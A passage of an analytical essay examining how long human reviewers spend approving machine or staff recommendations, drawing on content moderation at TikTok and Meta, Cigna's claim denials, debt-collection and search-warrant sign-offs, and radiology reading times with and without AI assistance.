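Most of these quotas date from a time when people decided a larger share of cases. In October 2024 TikTok said that automation removed 80% of the content that broke its rules (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). After announcing hundreds of job cuts in London in August 2025, it gave Wootton-Cane a figure of 91%. For the second quarter of 2026 it reported a figure of more than 97%, out of some 188 million removed videos (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). The three percentages may be defined slightly differently, but automation's share is clearly rising. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports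 further layoffs affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain.

Based on TikTok's figures, people decided at most about 5.6 million of that quarter's removals. They also watched and left up an unknown number of videos.

Meta, which owns Facebook, is also replacing human review with language models. By June 2026 the models had taken over about half of its requests for human review, according to 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta aims to raise that share to more than 90% for some formats by the end of the year.

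Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, while some of its employees describe "skeleton teams" and software that misses nuance. If people err in 10% of cases, 13% fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7%. But Meta's statement doesn't include the human error rate or how long those people had for each review. If their target was under a minute, some of the AI's advantage could come from the quota rushing them.

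Takedown counts from outside groups do not resolve the disagreement, because they do not show how many takedowns were mistakes. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026).

Appeals at Meta still usually go to people. When AI made the first decision, the person handling the appeal reviews a machine's judgement, knowing that the user objects to it. Review times would probably now be most revealing for these appeals, but none of the moderators' accounts gives a handling time or a reversal rate for an appeals queue.

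The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse their decisions. The reversal rate can differ from the error rate because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and users appeal 50 of the wrongful removals and 90 of the rightful ones. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 36% of the decisions it reconsiders, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so a reversal rate for all complaints can mix wrongful removals with wrongful refusals to remove.

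The Act also requires reporting of the median time taken to decide a complaint, but that includes the time the complaint spent waiting in a queue. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured how long the social network Bluesky took to label posts and found that one label was applied more slowly than expected for an automated one. According to Bluesky's own report, moderators had mostly applied this label when users appealed against software's misclassification of figurative art. The delay correctly indicated that a person was involved, but not how long that person spent looking at the picture.

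## Sign-off logs in insurance, debt collection and search warrants

Review time excludes time spent waiting in a queue if the records show how long the signer had each item in front of them. Such records have come to light for American insurance doctors, debt-collection lawyers and judges who signed off on what a computer or another person had prepared. In the debt-collection cases, courts also had to decide how much review time mattered.

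### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it covers each one. Software compares the codes on a bill with the list. If they do not match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The software recommends refusing payment, so a doctor who rubber-stamps the recommendation denies the claim.

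Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described a faster pace, saying "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," which is 0.2 seconds per claim. Both rates could be right if other doctors were slower or signed smaller batches.

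The average time per claim can be misleading when doctors sign in batches. A doctor who denies 50 claims with one click has made one decision, and the average divides the time it took by 50. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the batch takes a minute, during which the doctor could have glanced down the whole list, studied one claim and ignored the other 49, or waited for the page to load. It would be more useful to know how long each batch was open and how often a doctor removed a claim from it.

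The totals for individual doctors are stronger evidence because they do not depend on how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds. An internal spreadsheet credited one medical director with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds, enough for an average adult to read about 38 words. This fits former employees' accounts that the doctors never saw the patients' records. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

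Signing in batches can be reasonable if the items are alike in every relevant way. If 50 bills all pair the same test with the same excluded diagnosis, a reviewer can check once that the rule covers them. But a reviewer who checks only the rule can't tell whether one of the patients is an exception. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The lack of individual review was not the only problem, since the second doctor had considered his records.

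Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a fuller reply that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said PxDx uses code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, runs only after the patient has been treated, and pays most of the claims automatically. It put PxDx denials at less than 1% of all its claims.

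That percentage is compatible with 300,000 denials in two months if Cigna handled more than 30 million claims in that time, or about 1.7 for each of its 18 million members. Matching codes by a fixed rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, and a doctor can rubber-stamp its output as easily as a neural network's. The timing of the denials matters more than the label, because refusing to pay for a finished blood test does less harm than refusing the test, and Cigna can reverse the decision on appeal. But Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, and at that rate about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never be reviewed again. The July statement does not include how long the doctors spent on a claim or what they looked at.

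Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software" would have difficulty complying with state law. A congressional committee and the US Department of Labor opened inquiries into PxDx, and the department was still examining such practices in April 2024.

### Four minutes for a prior authorisation

Cigna allowed much more time for prior authorisations, the approvals patients need before an expensive treatment. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, examined the spreadsheets Cigna used to track its medical directors in early 2022. These listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. In these cases a nurse, rather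 than a machine, recommended the denial.

Cigna said that the handle time was the average time its doctors took. Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna until 2022, and other doctors said it was the most they should spend. The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a percentage, and the two reporters worked out a formula that reproduced it for 87% of the doctors and came within two percentage points for all but one of the rest:

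score = (cases of each type × handle time for that type, added up) ÷ hours worked

A doctor who decided 84 prior authorisations in an eight-hour day would score 70%, because 84 cases at four minutes each come to 336 of the 480 minutes. The average review took 5.7 minutes if the doctor spent the whole day on reviews, but four minutes if meetings and training took up the other 144 minutes. The score is the same either way, so it cannot show how long a review took.

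Cigna and the doctors may both be right about the four minutes, because an average becomes a target once managers require a certain score. In 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70%, slightly below the median, or risk dismissal. Such pressure can also lower the average. Suppose five doctors take two, three, four, five and six minutes per case, for an average of four. If the two slowest speed up to four minutes, the average falls to 3.4. A company that then adopted the new average would tighten the target without anyone having decided that less time was enough.

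Day used her extra time to check the nurses' files against the medical records. In one case, the nurse had entered the mother's name instead of the name of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. In another, the nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, but the injury was to the hip. Two former medical directors said people at Cigna used the phrase "click and close" for copying the nurse's wording and moving on. A doctor who did that would have missed both errors. These examples don't show how often a longer review finds such errors. Day said she asked how many decisions Cigna's doctors had to reverse on appeal, but nobody would tell her.

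The two sides also disagree about whether approving or denying a claim is quicker. Cigna said approving everything would be far quicker, since a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data and a letter. Another former medical director said denial was quicker, because the nurse had already written the reasons. If so, a doctor short of time would tend to deny the claim, even without being told to. Cigna also called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it does not allow its doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation. It said the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, but did not say what was wrong with it.

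### Four seconds for a lawsuit

In October 2011 the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt of about $8,000, on behalf of a company that had bought the debt. Bock settled for $3,000. He also sued the firm under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law that forbids debt collectors from making misleading statements. He argued that the firm's complaint, the document that opened its lawsuit, was misleading because a lawyer's signature on it implied that a lawyer had considered the case, when none had.

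In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge McNulty (2014) described how the firm produced its complaints. The client sent the account data electronically. Staff checked that nothing was missing, and software removed debtors who were dead or bankrupt or had no verifiable address. The firm then sent a letter and waited 35 days, after which other staff checked the data again and used it to fill in a standard complaint. The draft then went into a queue for Ralph Gulko, the only lawyer in the process. One of his screens showed the complaint, and the other a summary of the data with any warnings from the earlier checks. If everything matched, he typed "GD", for "good", and the software added his signature.

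The firm's computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10. An estimate based only on the daily total and an assumed eight-hour day would be 43 seconds per complaint, more than ten times what the log recorded for Bock.

The allegations against Bock run to about 70 words, which an average adult would need almost 18 seconds to read. They also contain a visible mistake, since the form's wording makes the bank that issued the card look like a defendant. But Gulko did not approve everything. He compared names and amounts and looked for warnings, which could have led him to reject a complaint. This was a much smaller check than his signature implied.

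McNulty ruled for Bock. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it, and has also made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support the claim. He wrote that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it", but he set no minimum time.

McNulty counted the short time against the firm on both requirements, but he had more direct evidence on the second. Neither the firm's staff nor its computers had checked Bock's agreement with the bank or the contract that supposedly transferred the debt. If Gulko had studied the same two screens for ten minutes, he might have reviewed the complaint carefully, but he still would not have known whether his client owned the debt. McNulty added that the four seconds might matter less if a lawyer had learned the documents' contents some other way. A short review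 time may therefore be weaker evidence of rubber-stamping when the reviewer did the work beforehand.

Pressler argued that its staff and software had already checked the claim. McNulty rejected this argument because those checks mostly covered basic data about the debtor and because earlier rulings required the lawyer's own judgement. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), a federal appeals court found a violation where a lawyer had spent a few seconds on each account, looking only for gaps and errors in the data. In *Miller v. Upton* (2009), a judge held that a review by someone else, even another lawyer, could not replace a review by the lawyer who signed.

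An appeals court sent Bock's case back to the district court to decide whether Bock had suffered an injury concrete enough to sue over. In 2017 the district court held that the lack of meaningful involvement by a lawyer was such an injury, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017). It also ruled for Bock a second time, as insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff* reported.

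Consumer Financial Services Law (2016) noted a string of decisions that declined to extend the ruling to other debtors in New Jersey. In one of them, the court called the debtor's allegations speculative because he or she had not stated how many lawyers the firm employed, how many had reviewed the complaint or over what period. Bock had the log, but an outsider without one would need much the same facts to calculate an implied review time.

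### When lawyers design the process instead

Four years after the first Bock ruling, a court in Ohio ruled for a law firm whose lawyers had spent no time on most individual accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had sued Weltman, Weinberg and Reis over 4.2 million letters demanding payment that the firm sent between July 2011 and October 2017. The letters carried the firm's name and the words "Attorneys at Law", and the CFPB argued that they falsely implied that lawyers were meaningfully involved.

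In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.*, Judge Nugent (2018) accepted that the firm did not require a lawyer to review each account, and that its lawyers formed no view on whether a particular debt was valid before the letter went out. He still found them "meaningfully and substantially involved". They had vetted the creditors, obtained warranties that the debts were valid and examined samples of the paperwork. They had also written the letters and the rules that software used to remove accounts that should not receive one, and they supervised and audited the staff. Nugent said there is no specific test for meaningful involvement and a court must consider all the circumstances. An advisory jury had also concluded that the CFPB had not proved a lack of involvement. The jury thought the letters were misleading in some respect, but Nugent did not adopt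 that finding.

The two judges were answering different questions. Gulko had signed a complaint, and under court rules a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has read the complaint and made an inquiry. No individual lawyer signed Weltman's letters, which did not mention a lawsuit or claim that a lawyer had reviewed the account. Weltman required a lawyer to review an account only before suing. The CFPB's claim also failed because the agency had not shown that the words "Attorneys at Law" affected anyone's decision to pay.

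The reasoning conflicts in part with older cases. McNulty describes *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), in which a lawyer had approved a form letter and the computerised procedure for sending about a million copies a year. A federal appeals court found the letters misleading because he had not reviewed the individual debtors' files. That lawyer had helped to design the process too, but unlike Weltman's letters, his carried a copy of his signature.

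Legal questions aside, there is a good argument that designing a process can be a form of scrutiny. A lawyer who writes a rule that removes every debt too old to sue over protects more people than one who checks for such debts quickly, hundreds of times a day. Software also applies the rule the same way to the last account of the day as to the first. Review time per item hardly reflects this design work. If Weltman's lawyers had spent 1,000 hours on it, they would have added less than one second per letter.

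Individual review would also have taken a lot of lawyers' time. Weltman had 20 to 25 lawyers in its consumer collections department at the time of the trial. If 25 lawyers had divided the letters equally and done nothing else, each would have had about 107 to review every working day, or four and a half minutes per letter.

But a designed process catches only the errors its designers thought of, and it misses the others every time. At Pressler, none of the automated checks covered the transfer of the debt, so checking the same data more carefully would not have helped. A bad design decision can also go unnoticed, because one wrong rule produces thousands of identical errors, and each looks correct when checked against the rule. The best evidence that a design works is an error rate from a careful audit of individual cases. Neither opinion reports one, although Nugent noted that the CFPB had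 offered no evidence of harm to any consumer.

Muney defended PxDx on similar grounds. He said that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that requiring doctors to review each one would be an "administrative hassle". On this view, the medical judgement was made when the list was drawn up. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage, which it had been paying for in every case without looking at the patient's file. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in a presentation that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, but would also create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test, and in effect began denying some of these claims, still without reviewing them. Even a medically sound list might not satisfy a state law that requires a doctor to evaluate each case.

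### Search warrants in Utah

The largest set of logged review times comes from search warrants in Utah, where no machine makes a recommendation. A police officer who wants to search a home or a phone writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and sends it to a judge through a state computer system. The judge approves the request if the affidavit gives probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. The system records, to the second, when the judge first opens the affidavit and when the judge decides.

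de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds. Approvals took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds, and a tenth of them took less than 57 seconds. Judges approved over 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% in the end.

These judges approved other people's requests quickly and almost every time, with no machine to defer to. Similar figures for reviewers of a machine would therefore not be enough to show automation bias. The computer system does not seem to be the cause of the speed, since a 1985 study observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

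De Figueiredo and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the short review times. Applications for a blood test after suspected drink-driving are short and nearly identical, but excluding them raised the median review time for approvals by only 21 seconds. Excluding applications that judges had already seen once raised it by three seconds, and excluding affidavits that closely resembled others, such as those for warrants against several members of a group, lowered it slightly.

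They also compared review times with the length of the affidavits and found almost no linear relationship (a correlation of 0.069, where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect one). They concluded that judges had skimmed or not fully read at least half of the affidavits they approved. However, their medians for different kinds of crime suggest that length and review time are more closely related. The last column of the table gives a rough reading speed, the median length divided by the median time.

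| Type of crime | Median length | Median time to approve | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 words | 1 min 58 s | 335 words per minute |
| Property | 1,149 words | 3 min 22 s | 341 words per minute |
| Violent | 1,190 words | 3 min 17 s | 362 words per minute |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 words | 3 min 49 s | 371 words per minute |
| Other | 1,403 words | 3 min 25 s | 411 words per minute |

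Judges typically took longer over the kinds of warrant that had longer affidavits. The overall correlation may be so low partly because it is sensitive to extreme values, and the data include reviews that apparently lasted more than a day, probably because a judge had left the file open. The implied reading speeds are well above the adult average of 238 words per minute, but judges know the standard wording and can skip it. The facts of the case make up about half of a typical affidavit, with a median of 465 words. An average adult could read that many words in just under two minutes, leaving almost a minute of the median approval time for thought.

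The typical review time is therefore consistent with a judge reading the facts and skipping the rest. The fastest reviews are harder to defend. De Figueiredo and colleagues examined 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less, excluding drink-driving cases and repeat applications, and found that the affidavits were about as long as the others. In one case, a judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit contained almost 2,700 words of dense facts, so reading it in that time would have required about 3,500 words per minute, far faster than anyone can read with understanding.

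Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly. The warrant named neither an owner nor a place, so on its face it covered anyone's phone of that description. The mistake was probably harmless, but anyone who read the warrant could have noticed it.

These examples do not establish that fast approvals contain more errors than slow ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and 40 of the fastest. They found weak cases in both groups but did not compare error rates. They also knew which warrants were the fast ones, which could have influenced what they noticed.

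The researchers did not conclude that the judges were purely rubber-stamping. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80%, and the slowest judge in one district took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. The police may account for part of the gap in approval rates, since officers said in interviews that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge was on duty.

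Denials took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. In principle a denial could be quicker, because a judge can stop reading after finding that one essential element is missing. De Figueiredo and colleagues take the pattern to mean that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. But the recorded time for a denial also includes the time the judge takes to give a reason.

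The data have other limits. Nobody knows how long an adequate review takes, and Utah does not keep the text of denied applications, so their length and content are unknown. Logged times include any idle time, but some could also be too short, because some judges reported that the system had logged them out mid-review, and the clock may have restarted when they logged back in. De Figueiredo and colleagues found no sign of this, but said they probably could not have detected it in their version of the data.

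A reviewer who reads slowly would also miss some mistakes. De Figueiredo and colleagues discuss the warrant behind the 2020 raid in Louisville, Kentucky, in which police killed Breonna Taylor. The judge reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes, an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds each. A careful judge could have noticed that the affidavit offered little or no evidence that police needed to enter without knocking. But investigators later found that officers had also lied in the affidavit, which the judge could not have discovered just by reading it.

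Utah's courts dispute the findings. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), they said they had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that by their own figures judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The researchers' three minutes is a median, but KSL called it an average too, which makes the two sides look four times apart. The mean in the researchers' data was 22 minutes 45 seconds, or 9 minutes 3 seconds after they removed 17 reviews that had apparently lasted more than 60 hours each. The courts' 12 minutes lies between these two means, so it could be correct even if half of all reviews took about three minutes or less.

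## Radiology reading times with and without AI

Utah's logs record how long judges took, but not which approvals were mistakes. In radiology, a biopsy or later scan often shows whether the radiologist was right, so researchers can compare reading times with what radiologists caught and missed. Many radiologists now also see an AI system's assessment of the image, and several studies have timed their readings with and without it.

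### Reading speed and missed findings

The most direct test of how reading speed affects errors is a small 2015 experiment that did not involve AI. Researchers measured how long each of five radiologists usually took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then reported 12 scans at that pace and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed.

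The difference was statistically significant, but 120 readings by five people is a small sample. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a similar objection from Muroff and Berlin, who found that many articles on the subject rely on a few radiologists reading a few scans. The experiment also made its five readers work faster than they would have chosen to, so it does not show that naturally fast radiologists miss more. According to the ACR Bulletin (2020), a publication of the American College of Radiology, there is no valid evidence that fast radiologists are reckless. Hurrying also does not increase every kind of error. In an earlier experiment, fourteen radiologists read 90 images at three speeds and raised fewer false alarms under time pressure.

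*Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) studied seven radiologists working at their own pace at two NHS hospitals. They had read 5,191 CT scans of the bowel, looking for cancer and for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared reading times only for scans that the radiologist had called normal. Measuring and describing a polyp takes time, so radiologists who found more polyps would otherwise have looked slower.

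Radiologists who took longer over normal scans than their colleagues at the same hospital found slightly more polyps. A 16% longer reading time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate. Comparing the two hospitals gives the opposite result. Radiologists at the quicker hospital averaged 17.4 minutes per normal scan and found polyps in 12.2% of patients, while those at the other averaged 34.6 minutes and found them in 9.5%. The hospitals had different software and probably different patients, which is a good reason to compare radiologists only with their own colleagues.

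Detection also fell during the day. Radiologists found confirmed polyps in 12.3% of the first scans they read and 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. At the quicker hospital, they also sped up, from 19.9 to 16.4 minutes per scan. At the slower hospital, Obaro and colleagues found the same decline in detection but no change in reading time for normal scans. If tiredness was the cause, it made radiologists there less observant without making them faster, so nobody could have detected it from a log of reading times. The decline may instead have occurred because radiologists read some urgent cases first, though both hospitals normally worked in date order.

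AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that started from known reporting errors. Radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT scans with errors in their reports and 25.0 minutes on comparison scans. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant, but the times varied so much that the study would probably not have detected even a five-minute difference between the CT groups.

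Errors can accompany longer reading times. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study of brain and spine imaging that found this pattern, probably because difficult scans take longer and also produce more errors. The headline suggests that the errors themselves slow radiologists down, but a radiologist who overlooks something has no reason to slow down. Reading speed may also vary with the type of error. In an analysis of 254 neuroradiology errors, radiologists were reading about 6.0 cases an hour when they overlooked a finding and 5.0 when they saw it but misinterpreted it.

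Radiologists can also miss a finding because they stop looking once they have found another. *Satisfaction of search* tested this with pictures of forests that hid faint or obvious faces, allowing up to 30 seconds per picture. Both untrained participants and radiologists found faint faces less often when the picture also contained an obvious one, largely because they stopped searching early. Software that marks an obvious abnormality could plausibly have the same effect.

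### Sixteen seconds per mammogram

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, the largest study to report reading times with AI. PRAIM followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 through Germany's breast screening programme. Two radiologists independently read each woman's four images. If either saw anything suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her for more tests.

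The software came from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists who used Vara's viewer could see the tag before they opened the images. It rated another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but showed an alert for these only if the radiologist called the examination normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

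The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those with no tag and 99 seconds for those where the software's result contradicted the radiologist's reading of normal. The mean for examinations tagged as normal was 39 seconds, more than twice the median, so radiologists evidently spent much longer on some of them or left them open.

Radiologists in the AI group sent 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged examinations (5.2%) to a conference, which a radiologist who rubber-stamped the tags would never have done. The conferences recalled 1,905 of the women, and doctors confirmed 20 cancers.

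These figures alone are inconclusive, because an examination counted as part of the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer. In 59% of the group's examinations, the other radiologist did not use the viewer and so did not see the tag. In principle, all the doubts could have come from these radiologists.

The control group provides a rough check for rubber-stamping. The software analysed those examinations too but showed the results to neither radiologist, and 5.1% of the ones it considered normal went to a conference. If everyone who saw a tag in the AI group had approved it, only examinations with an unaided second reader could have gone to a conference, and the rate should have dropped to about 3% or less. The actual rate was 5.2%, which is hard to reconcile with wholesale rubber-stamping, even though the groups were not randomised.

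Doctors confirmed 25 cancers among the control group's 107,164 "normal" examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000, but only 20 in the AI group, or 1.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had 36. Perhaps some radiologists looked less carefully once they had seen the tag. But with so few cancers, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. Radiologists also chose which viewer to use for each examination, and some may have switched to the older one, which had better zoom, when a tagged examination looked odd. Cancers that everybody missed would be discovered only over several years, so the study could not measure what share of the software's mistakes radiologists caught in their quick readings.

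Radiologists were willing to reject the alerts, accepting 1,077 of the 2,233 they saw (48%). The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the screening would otherwise have missed. The median time of 99 seconds presumably includes the first reading as well as the second look, but it is consistent with radiologists reconsidering their decisions.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Slightly fewer women had to come back for tests when radiologists used AI. Much of the increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that does not always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

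The higher detection rate does not prove that 16 seconds was long enough. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls would have fallen by 15%. The quick readings therefore contributed very little to the improvement. They guarded against rare errors, and radiologists recalled about 95 women with tagged examinations for each cancer they found.

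It is also unclear whether the tag made anyone read faster. For technical reasons, the study could not measure reading times in the control group, and tagged examinations are easier on average, so radiologists might have read them quickly without the tag. The viewer could also show all the tagged examinations one after another, which saves time between cases.

### Faster reading with more misses, or fewer

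Another mammography study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), measured reading times with and without AI and found that faster reading went with more missed cancers. It used examinations of 758 Swedish women, half of whom received a breast cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists shared the work of reading each examination twice and discussing the suspicious ones. They did this first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it.

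With AI, the mean reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologists caught, fell from 81% to 75%. Specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists caught 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously caught. They also cleared 71 more healthy women, so the share of all decisions that were correct rose from 74% to 80%.

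The radiologists moved closer to the software's assessments but did not simply copy them. On its own, the software caught only 69% of the cancers. Between the two sessions, the radiologists changed 168 individual assessments from suspicious to normal and only six from normal to suspicious. About a third of those 168 changes were mistakes, though some may have had nothing to do with AI, since people sometimes judge the same image differently the second time.

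Before they had AI, these radiologists flagged examinations very freely, whereas the radiologists who originally screened the same women cleared 98% of the healthy ones. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that their readers gradually sensed how many cancers the set contained and became more suspicious. The software's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and using the software moved the readers back towards that standard. The results therefore cannot be applied directly to a screening clinic. They do help in interpreting the German figure, because even without AI these readers took an average of only 21 seconds to decide.

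In a study of brain scans, by contrast, radiologists read faster with AI and missed fewer aneurysms, which are artery bulges that can burst. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms in 20 scans. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. With AI, the mean reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, and specificity stayed at 79%.

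The false marks influenced the least experienced readers most. Without AI, the three trainees rated the harmless structures as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they did so in 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced radiologists gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

All the groups became faster with AI, the trainees by 28%, the middle group by 19% and the most experienced radiologists by 23%. With AI, the trainees took 164 seconds per scan and the most experienced radiologists took 118. Someone looking for automation bias in the reading times alone would probably have suspected the most experienced radiologists, who were the fastest but were not swayed by the false marks.

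### Chest X-rays

AI can also make reading slower. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared routine work at three South Korean health screening centres before and after they adopted AI. The median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds. The radiologists now had a second image to look at, which showed the software's findings. Of the X-rays the software flagged, they reported 343, more than half, as normal. A radiologist can evidently reject a machine's finding in well under a minute. The study did not establish whether the radiologists or the software were right in these cases.

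Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, got a different result at another South Korean hospital. Eleven radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months, with the AI results visible for two months and hidden for two. The mean reading time fell slightly with AI, from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The share of X-rays with an abnormality was also lower in the months with AI, which by itself would have reduced the mean by about 0.4 seconds.

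Comparing X-rays with the same AI result is more useful. When the software found nothing, showing its result cut the reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When it found something, the reading time hardly changed, going from 18.4 seconds without AI to 18.6 with it.

The software also analysed the X-rays whose results it did not show, so these figures provide the comparison missing from the German study. Radiologists who could not see the results were still 5.3 seconds faster on the X-rays that the software classified as normal. When they could see the results, the gap was 7.8 seconds. So about two thirds of the difference came from the images themselves, and a third from the radiologists' response to the AI. If the same proportions held for mammograms, which nobody has established, most of the difference between 16 and 30 seconds would have existed without the tag.

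Shin and colleagues suggest that radiologists finished sooner after a negative AI result because it gave them confidence, and stopped after a positive one to judge whether it was right. That may be a sensible way to divide their time, but it leaves less time to catch abnormalities the software missed. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether radiologists missed more abnormalities.

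*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy in an experiment with 227 radiologists. Participants looked at chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various conditions, sometimes with the AI's estimates and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared their answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists. Participants had no time limit and took an average of 2.79 minutes per patient.

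AI made the radiologists about 4% slower, or roughly seven seconds per patient, and did not improve their average accuracy. Their estimates moved closer to the software's, which was more accurate than 78% of the participants. But they did better with AI only when the software was confident that a condition was absent, and did worse when it was unsure, so the effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that would produce this pattern. Radiologists gave the software's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both judgements came partly from the same X-ray. If a shadow looks suspicious to the radiologist and also raises the software's estimate, a radiologist who treats the two as independent partly counts the shadow twice. Radiologists made this mistake despite spending nearly three minutes per patient.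 The clinical history, which contained new information, did improve their accuracy.

### When the clock starts and stops

Average reading times for a chest X-ray range from under 11 seconds to almost three minutes, mainly because the researchers timed different tasks.

| Study | Images | Without AI | With AI | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Breast ultrasound | 6 s (median) | 3 s (median) | From display of the case to a decision and score, including a box around the lesion |
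| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Mammograms | 21 s (mean) | 13 s (mean) | From display of the images to the decision whether to flag them |
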